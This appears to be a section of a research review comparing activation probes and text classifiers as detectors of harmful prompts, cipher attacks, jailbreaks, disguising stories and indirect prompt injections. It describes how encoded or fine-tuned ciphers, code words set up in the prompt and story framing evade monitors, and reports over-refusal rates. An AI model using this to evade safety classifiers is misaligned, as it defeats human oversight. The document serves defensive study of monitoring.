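He, Sel and colleagues (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026) tested whether a probe's accuracy on encoded text depends on the model's ability to decode it. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and encoded the users' messages with five ciphers that the model couldn't read. The probe's AUROC was about 0.60, not much better than guessing. They then fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers and applied the same probe without retraining it. Its AUROC rose to as much as 0.989, close to the 0.999 it scored on plain text.

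The probe did poorly before fine-tuning, which suggests that it wasn't simply reacting to the strange appearance of the text. Once the model could decode the ciphers, its activations evidently resembled those for plain text closely enough for the probe's old weights to work.

However, the near-perfect score on plain text suggests that the test was easy. In one of the group's main tests, the harmful conversations came from people attacking a model and the harmless ones from everyday chat, so the two differed in subject as well as harmfulness. One of the group's training sets also consisted of attacks that split up the request or disguised the reply, so the probe in the cipher test may have been trained on some disguised text. The group didn't report how a text classifier performed on the same ciphers.

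Zhang and colleagues got a much weaker result with a harder test. They trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless prompts with matching themes, then applied it to encoded prompts. At first, the probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly in all four models tested. But the encoded prompts were versions of the same prompts it had trained on, so it could succeed by recognising individual prompts. On encoded versions of prompts it hadn't trained on, its AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81. That was below what probes achieved on unfamiliar plain prompts in the same models, and the group withdrew its original finding.

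He and colleagues used separate training and test data, so the same mistake doesn't explain their high score. They may have scored higher because they had far more training examples, fine-tuned the model on the ciphers, or used easier harmless conversations. Together, the two results suggest that some information about harm survives encoding, but that a probe trained on plain text may lose a lot of accuracy when the harmless text is on similar subjects.

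An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 may not mean that a probe has detected harm. In Zhang and colleagues' data, harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74. That difference in length alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, and encoding preserves much of it. The group's probe seemed to work on 14 of 15 encodings when they compared its results with chance, but on only two when they compared them with its results on encodings that the models couldn't decode.

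### Ciphers taught through fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. An attacker can use this to teach the model a cipher, and then send it harmful requests in that cipher. Filters on the training data may not flag it, because it looks harmless or meaningless.

Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). They made seven versions of Llama 3.1 70B that could answer harmful requests in different ciphers, and other versions fine-tuned for ordinary purposes such as chat and questions about proteins. They trained a linear probe on several of these versions together, including four of the cipher-trained ones. The probe read the last token's activations in one middle layer.

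They compared the probe with two prompted classifiers. One was a Claude Sonnet model instructed to judge both the prompt and the reply. The other was the fine-tuned model itself, asked to judge whether the text was safe. This table gives the share of harmful requests that each detector missed.

| Type of cipher | In the probe's training data? | Probe | Claude Sonnet | The fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
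| Number code | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Letter substitution, two keys | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Message hidden in ordinary-looking text | Yes | 0.0% | 54.2% | 12.6% |
| Letter substitution, new key | No, but similar ones were | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Message hidden in text, new variant | No, but a similar one was | 0.7% | 19.3% | 11.5% |
| Grid cipher | No, nor was any of its family | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

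OpenAI's moderation filter, an ordinary text classifier, missed at least 99.8% of the requests in every cipher.

Claude caught every request written in a visible cipher. It had been warned about encoded content and told to mark anything doubtful as unsafe, so it could flag gibberish without understanding it. Flagging gibberish doesn't work when a request is hidden in text that looks normal, and Claude missed many of those requests.

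The fine-tuned model had learned the ciphers, and it missed far fewer hidden messages than Claude did. Being able to decode the text seems to help a prompted classifier, although the two models also had different instructions. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the probe that read its activations, possibly because the probe had learned from labelled examples while the model had only instructions. A company can't rely on the fine-tuned model as a judge, since an attacker who controls its training data could teach it to approve harmful text.

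The probe held up well on ciphers absent from its training data, but a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding a single family of ciphers to the training data improved it sharply. The plain-text probe's poor results seem to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a probe needed no retraining. This may be partly because Youstra and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold, while He and colleagues measured AUROC. A general drop in scores, like the one in low-resource languages, could lower accuracy without affecting AUROC.

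### Does the probe detect harm or the cipher?

The cipher benchmark has a serious gap. Every request in cipher was harmful, because the group did not define harmless use of the cipher-trained models, so a detector that flagged all ciphers would have scored perfectly on those requests. The probe can't be only a cipher detector, because it also did almost perfectly on the ordinary fine-tuned models, whose tests included harmful requests in plain text. But it may have learned to flag both plain harmful requests and anything in cipher. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly, which would fit that explanation as well as a general ability to detect encoded harm.

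Youstra and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless examples, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this 500 times, and the first 100 probes all separated the examples almost perfectly. They concluded that the model represents harm in many directions at once, so a defence based on a single direction could miss some of it. But text in cipher differs from ordinary text in many ways besides harm, and many probes could also succeed by detecting those differences.

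In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues encoded harmful and harmless requests with look-alike characters and told the models about the encoding. They measured refusals by the models themselves, not verdicts from a detector. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests, but it also refused 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 10% in plain text. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama above Qwen, although Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful.

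In Llama, the main cause was the instructions rather than the characters. Llama still refused 83% of harmless requests when they were in plain text but came with the same instructions. In Qwen, the instructions made almost no difference, and the loss came from the characters. Either the instructions or the characters could mislead a detector, so a proper test requires harmless text in the same cipher and with the same instructions.

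A company might block all ciphers, since few customers need them, and then it wouldn't need to know whether the probe had detected the harm or only the cipher. That distinction still matters for the argument about activations, because a text classifier can also learn to recognise a visible cipher.

### Disguises that only the prompt explains

Some disguised replies, such as those that call reagents "food flavorings", don't contain enough information for any output-only classifier to classify them reliably. An attacker who set up the code words in the prompt could receive the same reply as a baker. The classifier must give both replies the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong regardless of its size or training.

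Cunningham and colleagues tested how much the missing context mattered by paying people to attack both their older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier that replaced it. The attackers looked for one method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards.

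| | Prompt and output-only classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Queries by attackers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Methods that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a method | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

Attackers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the older system, but the counts are small. They found two in 226,000 queries, and at the older system's rate they would have found about four. If the systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

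The two systems also protected different models, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size may matter more. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, whereas the older system's output-only classifier was a smaller model. The newer system used about 50% more compute overall, and some of its improvement could come from the larger classifier rather than the added context.

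Missing context must still explain part of the older classifier's weakness, because attackers got past it by using innocent names for chemicals. A text classifier can fix that part by reading the prompt as well as the output, without access to the model's activations. Context matters less for standard encodings, because a classifier can often interpret them without the prompt, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

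This also narrows the cases in which a probe should have an advantage. An attacker who invents a disguise usually has to explain it to the model in the prompt, so an exchange classifier receives the same explanation. The classifier may still fail to follow a complicated explanation, especially if it is much smaller than the model. A probe is more likely to have an advantage when the attacker has taught the model the cipher through fine-tuning, because the cipher is then stored in the model's weights and not explained in the conversation.

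### Known jailbreaks and harmful stories

Kramár and colleagues tested two disguises that mostly leave the request readable and were absent from the probes' training data. For the first, they applied published jailbreak methods, such as adding a particular string of text to the end of a prompt, to their short requests for help with cyberattacks. For the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short request as a story that naturally included the attack. Another model checked that the replies to these stories were harmful.

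The results for the original short attacks are the baseline for seeing what each disguise changed. The last column shows false alarms on undisguised, harmless security questions.

| Detector | Misses, short attacks | Misses, known jailbreaks | Misses, stories | False alarms, security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |
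| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 25.50% |
| Rolling-attention probe (the group's selected probe) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Rolling-attention probe, switched to a hard maximum | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| Attention probe, softmax | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 10.07% |
| AlphaEvolve probe, early version | 9.28% | 42.28% | 28.07% | 8.05% |
| AlphaEvolve probe, later version | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 5.37% |
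| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 16.78% |

The selected probe matched Flash on the original attacks and did much better on the jailbreaks, but it missed twice as many of the stories as Flash did. Neither probes nor text classifiers are therefore better on every kind of input.

The selected probe missed fewer attacks with a jailbreak added than without one. Pro also improved, while Flash stayed about the same. The jailbreaks may have made the requests look more suspicious. But the group added them only to harmful requests, so the results don't show how often the probe would flag a harmless request with the same text around it. Llama's refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that such false positives could be common.

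The jailbreak test is also less varied than its size suggests. It has 17,108 cases, but the percentages for the short attacks are consistent with a set of 431 requests, which would mean about 40 versions of each. A probe that handles one common method badly could miss hundreds of cases for the same reason.

The linear probe misses jailbreaks mostly because of how its token scores are combined. Averaging over all tokens missed 70% of jailbreaks, while taking the highest running average, without retraining, missed 3%. False alarms on ordinary short coding prompts stayed at about 1%, but the second method raised more of them on harmless security questions, as it had on long prompts and multi-turn conversations. A jailbreak probably dilutes the average in the same way as surrounding code, although over much shorter distances. The softmax attention probe, which failed on very long prompts, did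 not have this problem with jailbreaks.

The early AlphaEvolve probe missed 42% of the jailbreaks. Dilution doesn't explain this, since the probe used a form of hard maximum. AlphaEvolve's search scored candidate designs without using jailbreaks, but it seems to have used some stories. As one might expect from such a search, the early probe did much better than the selected probe on stories and much worse on jailbreaks. But the later AlphaEvolve probe missed only 11% of the jailbreaks, so leaving them out of the search didn't make failure inevitable.

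The selected probe's weakness on stories also comes partly from how it combines token scores. Switching it to a hard maximum, which uses only the highest token score, cut its misses from 183 of the 431 stories to 99, compared with 89 for Flash. False alarms on the 298 harmless security questions rose from 20 to 38, compared with 42 for Flash. With that change, the probe was about as good as Flash on these two sets and still better on jailbreaks. Perhaps stories spread out the harmful words, so some single tokens score high but few ten-token windows have a high average.

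Prompted classifiers also missed stories. Flash's miss rate more than doubled on them, and Flash-Lite missed almost as many as the selected probe. The later AlphaEvolve probe missed fewer stories than Pro but raised slightly more false alarms on security questions. So the results don't show that text classifiers in general handle stories better than probes.

All of these detectors read only the prompt, while the check that the stories were harmful used the model's reply. Some stories may show little sign of harm until the model answers them. A classifier that reads both prompt and reply, or a probe on the reply, might catch more, but the group tested neither. Attackers who keep adapting their prompts to a particular defence can still defeat both probes and text classifiers.

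## How do the two detectors cope with kinds of misuse absent from their training data?

Attackers not only reword requests to disguise them but also find new things to ask for. A detector trained on requests for malware and bombs may receive an email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The usual test is a poor measure of how it would cope. Researchers pool several public datasets, train on most of the pool and test on the rest, so the detector has already trained on examples from every dataset in the test.

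The leave-one-dataset-out test removes this overlap. Researchers train a detector on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, applied this test to linear probes. Fomin collected 18 public datasets and merged two that were nearly identical in design, leaving 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious.

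The attacks include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, and attempts to extract a secret password from a model. They also include indirect prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in material the model processes for someone else, such as an email or the output of a software tool. All the detectors in the study classify the input, not the model's reply.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

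On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, a drop of 0.084. The drop was 0.080 on Gemma 3 27B, and 0.154 and 0.165 on two small Qwen models.

Some of this loss comes from shifting scores, as it did in low-resource languages. Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 probes before computing the AUROC, and a score of 0.3 may mean something different for each probe. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

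*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five probe designs, some of them modelled on Google's, using 29 datasets. It computed the AUROC separately for each held-out dataset, so that shifts in scores between datasets would not affect the result. The AUROC still fell, from 0.998 on familiar data to an average of between 0.81 and 0.92 on unfamiliar data, depending on the design. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks in familiar data but an average of only 38.9% in unfamiliar datasets, even though the threshold was reset for each one. These two percentages cover different mixes of datasets, but the gap is far too large for thresholds alone to explain.

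The choice of held-out dataset mattered more than the choice of probe. Fomin's results vary just as much. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, another collection of direct harmful requests. It caught 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, while the same kind of probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

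### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

Holding out one dataset doesn't guarantee that its attacks are new, because another dataset used for training may contain the same kind of attack. Fomin therefore also held out whole categories of attack.

| Prompts tested | Correct with only that dataset held out | Correct with the whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
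| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Training on one set of harmful requests helped the probe with the other, probably because the two sets produce similar activations. For indirect injections, adding the other injection datasets to the training data made almost no difference overall, and leaving them out improved the probe by 9.9 points on one set of malicious emails. A probe trained on one attack therefore doesn't necessarily learn anything that helps it detect another in the same category. The result for jailbreaks is harder to interpret because several mixed datasets outside the category also contain jailbreaks.

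In their January 2026 papers, Kramár and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers each compared their detectors on a single field of misuse, so the papers don't measure how much accuracy a detector loses on kinds of misuse absent from its training data.

### The same model as a probe and as a judge

Fomin compared the Llama probe with Meta's guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Prompt Guard 2, and with a "judge", which is Llama 3.1 8B instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught. The row below each text classifier shows the probe with its threshold set to match that classifier's false-alarm rate on five harmless datasets.

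| Detector | False alarms | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool output | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not tested | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not tested | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
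| Llama judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

The probe did better than Llama Guard and the judge on most kinds of attack, but not on direct harmful requests. At the strictest setting, which is closest to what a company would use to block replies, Prompt Guard beat the probe on every kind of attack except direct harmful requests.

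The judge and the probe are the most informative pair because they use the same model. The judge caught 85.8% of direct harmful requests and the probe 67.0%. On indirect injections, the judge caught 7.1% and the probe 64.9%. (At its default threshold, the probe caught 69.7% of direct requests and 66.7% of injections, but also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts.) The underlying model's knowledge can't explain these differences, since both detectors rely on activations computed by the same weights.

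A more likely explanation is that the probe's training labels counted injections as malicious, whereas the judge had to decide whether a prompt was unsafe. An injection can look innocent on its own. In one of Fomin's examples, a product description from a shopping site contains a request to email the user's Google search history to a particular address. The request is malicious only because it comes from the product page and not from the user.

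The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. In a smaller test, the judge caught 11.0% of indirect injections with its original instructions, with 1.4% false alarms. Telling it to look for indirect injection raised the share caught to 23.5%, and adding three examples raised it to 46.0%, with 3.5% false alarms. The probe, which was trained on tens of thousands of examples, caught 68.2% at about the same false-alarm rate, so three examples removed much of the gap. Telling the judge that it was a security analyst raised the share caught to 93.0%, but it then flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. Fomin did not fine-tune Llama on the probe's training data, so the results don't show whether a text classifier trained that way could close the rest of the gap.

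The probe's lead on injections may also be smaller than it looks. More than half of the indirect injections come from BIPIA, a dataset that also contains some harmless prompts in the same format. When Fomin held BIPIA out of training, the probe's AUROC on it was only 0.655. A probe that separates malicious from harmless prompts this poorly would probably flag many harmless emails too. The table's false-alarm rates don't include such mistakes because those rates come from other datasets.

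The results for injections in tool output have a similar weakness. All of the tool-use prompts were attacks, so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging anything that looked like tool use. When David and colleagues held out a dataset of harmless conversations involving tools, all five probe designs flagged more than 97% of it, even though the training data included another harmless tool-use dataset. The probe's 94.5% may therefore reflect the format of the prompts more than the attacks in them.

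If either detector can block a prompt, these figures mean that adding the judge would reduce the probe's misses on indirect injections by at most 7.1 points, from 35.1% to 28.0%. On direct harmful requests, the two together would miss between 0% and 14.2%, depending on how much their misses overlap, which Fomin doesn't report.

### How much of the text classifiers' weakness is training?

The guard models' results largely match their purposes. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harmful content in conversations, and it caught almost all direct harmful requests but few injections or attempts to extract a password. Prompt Guard, which Meta trained to detect attacks on the model itself, caught every password extraction attempt but missed most direct harmful requests.

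Fomin also tested two prompt-injection classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned from the same small model, DeBERTa. ProtectAI's classifier caught every password extraction attempt and 74% of jailbreaks, but only 8% of indirect injections and none of the direct harmful requests. It flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's classifier caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Since both started from the same model, their opposite failures must come from how their developers trained them or set their thresholds, rather than from a general limit of classifying text.

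However, the comparison with the probe isn't controlled. Fomin knew exactly which datasets each probe had trained on but couldn't withhold any data from the text classifiers, which were already trained. Some of these classifiers may have trained on the same public attacks, which would make their scores too high, and others were never meant to detect injections.

Failures on tool use are harder to explain by gaps in training data. Llama Guard requires messages that alternate between a user and an assistant, and neither it nor Prompt Guard can represent the definitions of an AI agent's tools. Fomin calls this an architectural constraint, "not just a training-data gap", but it is specific to those two products. Fomin converted conversations to plain text for the DeBERTa classifiers and described the tools in ordinary text for the judge. ServiceNow's text classifier, AprielGuard, also did well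 on records from AI agents after training on similar ones.

### Dataset shortcuts

Of the 17 datasets in the test, 11 contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A probe can do well on these by recognizing where a prompt came from. For example, if all the training prompts that look like office emails come from the harmless Enron collection, the probe can learn that office emails are harmless. Such a rule, called a dataset shortcut, works only as long as new prompts come from the same sources.

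The activations contain a lot of information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source among the 18 datasets. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's activations and 96.6% of the time using the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

To find the features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in a probe trained on everything with its weight when one dataset was missing. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, then:

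retention = the lowest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A retention of 0.03 means removing a single dataset cuts the feature's weight by 97%. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counted these as shortcuts. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

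Deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the average AUROC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because the remaining features carried much of the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the loss of accuracy on new datasets.

Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either. They included giving small datasets more weight in training, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the probe to ignore differences between datasets. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset an example came from had the worst result, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some information about harm.

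The failure of these remedies is weak evidence against a training-data gap, because none of them adds examples of the missing kind. Datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts provide better evidence, because the probe can't classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. On one dataset that is half malicious, the probe's accuracy was 69.1% when the dataset was missing from training and 94.5% when training included other examples from it. On another, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.8%. The test prompts with and without that training data weren't the same, and the probe may have learned quirks in how each dataset's attacks were written. But a linear probe could evidently separate most of these prompts once it had suitable examples.

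### What a narrowly trained probe learns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper fall with much narrower training data in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with at most 500 examples from each. Across seven models, the probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of new examples from the same two datasets. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two harmful datasets that were not in the training data, the probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of the requests.

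The wording of the training data may explain much of this. The harmless examples were instructions, and at least one of the harmful datasets consisted of questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested whether wording affected the probes by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Individual words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest.

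A text classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on familiar data, and usually more than 95%. So a high score on familiar data doesn't show that a probe has learned to recognise harm. Wang and colleagues didn't report how this classifier did on the unfamiliar datasets, where it might have failed as badly as the probes.

When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of those in the two unfamiliar datasets and almost none of the ordinary harmless prompts. The models could therefore recognise the harm, but the probe had learned to use other information. Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 99% in this test, compared with 85.8% when Fomin used it as a judge on the same two datasets, though the two studies may have selected different requests.

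In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) examined the opposite gap, in which the harmless prompts are unfamiliar. Schwarz trained probes on five models using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and a similar form, but only one asked for something harmful. For example, one might be about spreading malware and the other about analysing it for a company under attack.

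The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the original thresholds, they still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. They had learned to recognise dangerous subjects rather than dangerous requests. Text classifiers based on words and short strings of letters also lost accuracy, so the problem isn't specific to activations. Training on matched pairs restored the probes' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the three models on which Schwarz tried it. This is close to the retraining experiment that would show whether a gap in the training data caused the failure, at least for the probes.

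### Better training data

More varied training data can make probes much more reliable under distribution shift. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment, whether or not the user meant any harm. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations in varied tones, styles and languages. They then used a classifier based on word counts to find and remove examples whose label was obvious from particular words, which made some shortcuts harder for the probes to learn.

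The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, conversations involving tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The group removed ambiguous cases from these datasets, which made the tests easier. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned its particular criteria for what counts as high-stakes.

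This experiment compares activations and text more fairly, because the group trained the probes and the text classifiers on the same conversations. The probes, which read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, had a higher average AUROC than both the fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat better than the probes. With the same training data, neither kind of detector clearly coped better with unfamiliar sources.

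Despite good AUROCs, the detectors again missed many cases at a strict threshold. With 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test dataset noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted classifier. The text classifiers didn't receive these extra examples, so it's unclear which kind of detector learns faster from a few new cases.

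*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found similar results for probes that detect when a model is being deceptive, using Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary examples, but their accuracy collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98 on styles that weren't in the training data. Changes of style are a milder test than new kinds of deception, though, and probes trained on one domain still transferred poorly to others.

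It may also be possible to improve probes without changing their training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B transferred well when they used only a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. On three held-out datasets, these probes did almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. This method keeps directions that transfer, whereas Fomin's similar remedy removed directions that identified the source. It is hard to know in advance which directions will transfer, but the paper found that a language model could identify some of them from examples of text that scored high or low on each.

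### Asking the model before reading its activations

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined the probe with part of what makes a judge work, an explicit instruction to classify the input. They added this short instruction after the user's message, directing the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of the instruction. The software discarded the instruction before the model wrote its reply, so the answer the user received didn't change.

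They tested this on 13 public datasets, each time leaving out the one being tested. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe was already more accurate. The gains were generally largest on the datasets where the probe had performed worst. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining what the letters meant, improved the AUROC about as much. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect on Llama's AUROC and raised Gemma's slightly. Telling the model to classify seems to make its activations for attacks from different sources more similar, at least on Gemma.

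The meaning of the labels mattered more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the Llama probe caught 19.6 percentage points more attacks when the labels were "malicious" and "benign", but 8.4 points fewer when they were "A" and "B". Results at this threshold varied widely between datasets, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

All 13 datasets consist of chat prompts. David and Fomin didn't test the method on records of tool use, where earlier probes had flagged nearly every conversation in one harmless dataset.

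## Why does a probe add more to a classifier than a second classifier does?

Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier together missed fewer attacks than two text classifiers did. All three detectors were trained on the same pool of data, so this is the best published evidence that detectors can share training data without making the same mistakes. The probe probably added more because its scores agreed less with the main classifier's than the second classifier's did, and because it was a better detector than the second classifier. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

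### Averaging the scores

After testing the Sonnet 4 probe, the Haiku exchange classifier and the smaller exchange classifier separately, Cunningham and colleagues tested them in pairs on the same 7,000 or so red-team exchanges about weapons. To combine two detectors, they took a weighted average of the raw scores:

combined score = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

For each pair, they chose the α that let the fewest attacks succeed, with the threshold again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

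The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either one alone. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only modestly. The paper shows these rates as bars in a chart, without numbers. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed.

An invented example shows what makes a good partner. Suppose a detector's threshold is 0 and its scores for attacks follow a bell curve centred 2.2 standard deviations above it, so it misses 1.4% of attacks. A second detector's scores have the same spread, and their correlation with the first detector's scores is ρ. The average of the two has a narrower spread:

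spread of the average = spread of one detector × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The lower the correlation, the more the two detectors' errors cancel out, and the fewer attacks fall below the threshold.

| Second detector's own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Miss rate of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 3.0% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| 3.0% | 0.4 | 0.7% |

If the second detector is both weaker than the first and similar to it, averaging the two with equal weights works worse than using the first alone. Even with the best possible weights, the pair would still miss almost 1.4%.

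In Anthropic's experiment, the probe was more accurate than the smaller text classifier and agreed less with the Haiku classifier. A fairer comparison would pair the Haiku classifier with another text classifier as accurate as the probe.

### What the lower correlation says about shared data

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how similarly the detectors ranked the red-team exchanges. The rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the Haiku classifier and the smaller text classifier. All three learned from the same data, so sharing training data isn't enough to make detectors rank attacks alike.

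The training was not identical, however. The probe learned from about a quarter of the exchanges, and adding more didn't improve it. For the probe, the researchers also replaced the yes-or-no labels with soft labels (probabilities such as 0.7) from another text classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

The soft labels could have raised or lowered the correlation. A probe trained to copy a text classifier should become more like text classifiers in general, which would make the low correlation more impressive. But if the other two detectors were trained on the yes-or-no labels, the probe may have differed from them partly because it was trained on different labels. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels was about as accurate, which suggests that the choice of labels made little difference, but the paper doesn't report that probe's rank correlation.

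A bigger problem is that the two text classifiers may be unusually alike, since both are language models from the same company, fine-tuned in the same way for the same task. The experiment shows that the probe resembles the Haiku classifier less than the other text classifier does. A text classifier built on another company's model might differ from the Haiku classifier as much as the probe does.

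The probe also uses Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to a larger class of models than Haiku, so it may contribute Sonnet's better understanding of chemistry and biology rather than anything specific to activations. Anthropic could test this with the text classifier it fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 to produce the soft labels. If that classifier agreed with the Haiku classifier as little as the probe did, the difference between the underlying models would explain the result. If it agreed much more, something about probes would have to explain it. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

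The experiment provides little evidence about gaps in the training data, because all the attacks concerned the kind of weapons that the data covered. A kind of misuse missing from the data could still defeat all three detectors. The limit of 20,000 tokens also excludes the very long prompts on which Google's detectors differed most. The result is therefore evidence that detectors trained on the same data do not always make the same errors, but only for the kinds of input that the data included.

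### Did the detectors miss different attacks?

The paper's caption for the rank correlations says the probe and the text classifiers make "more independent errors" than two text classifiers do. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) attributes the improvement to errors that are "somewhat uncorrelated". But a rank correlation compares how two detectors order all the inputs, and doesn't show whether both score the same attacks below a threshold.

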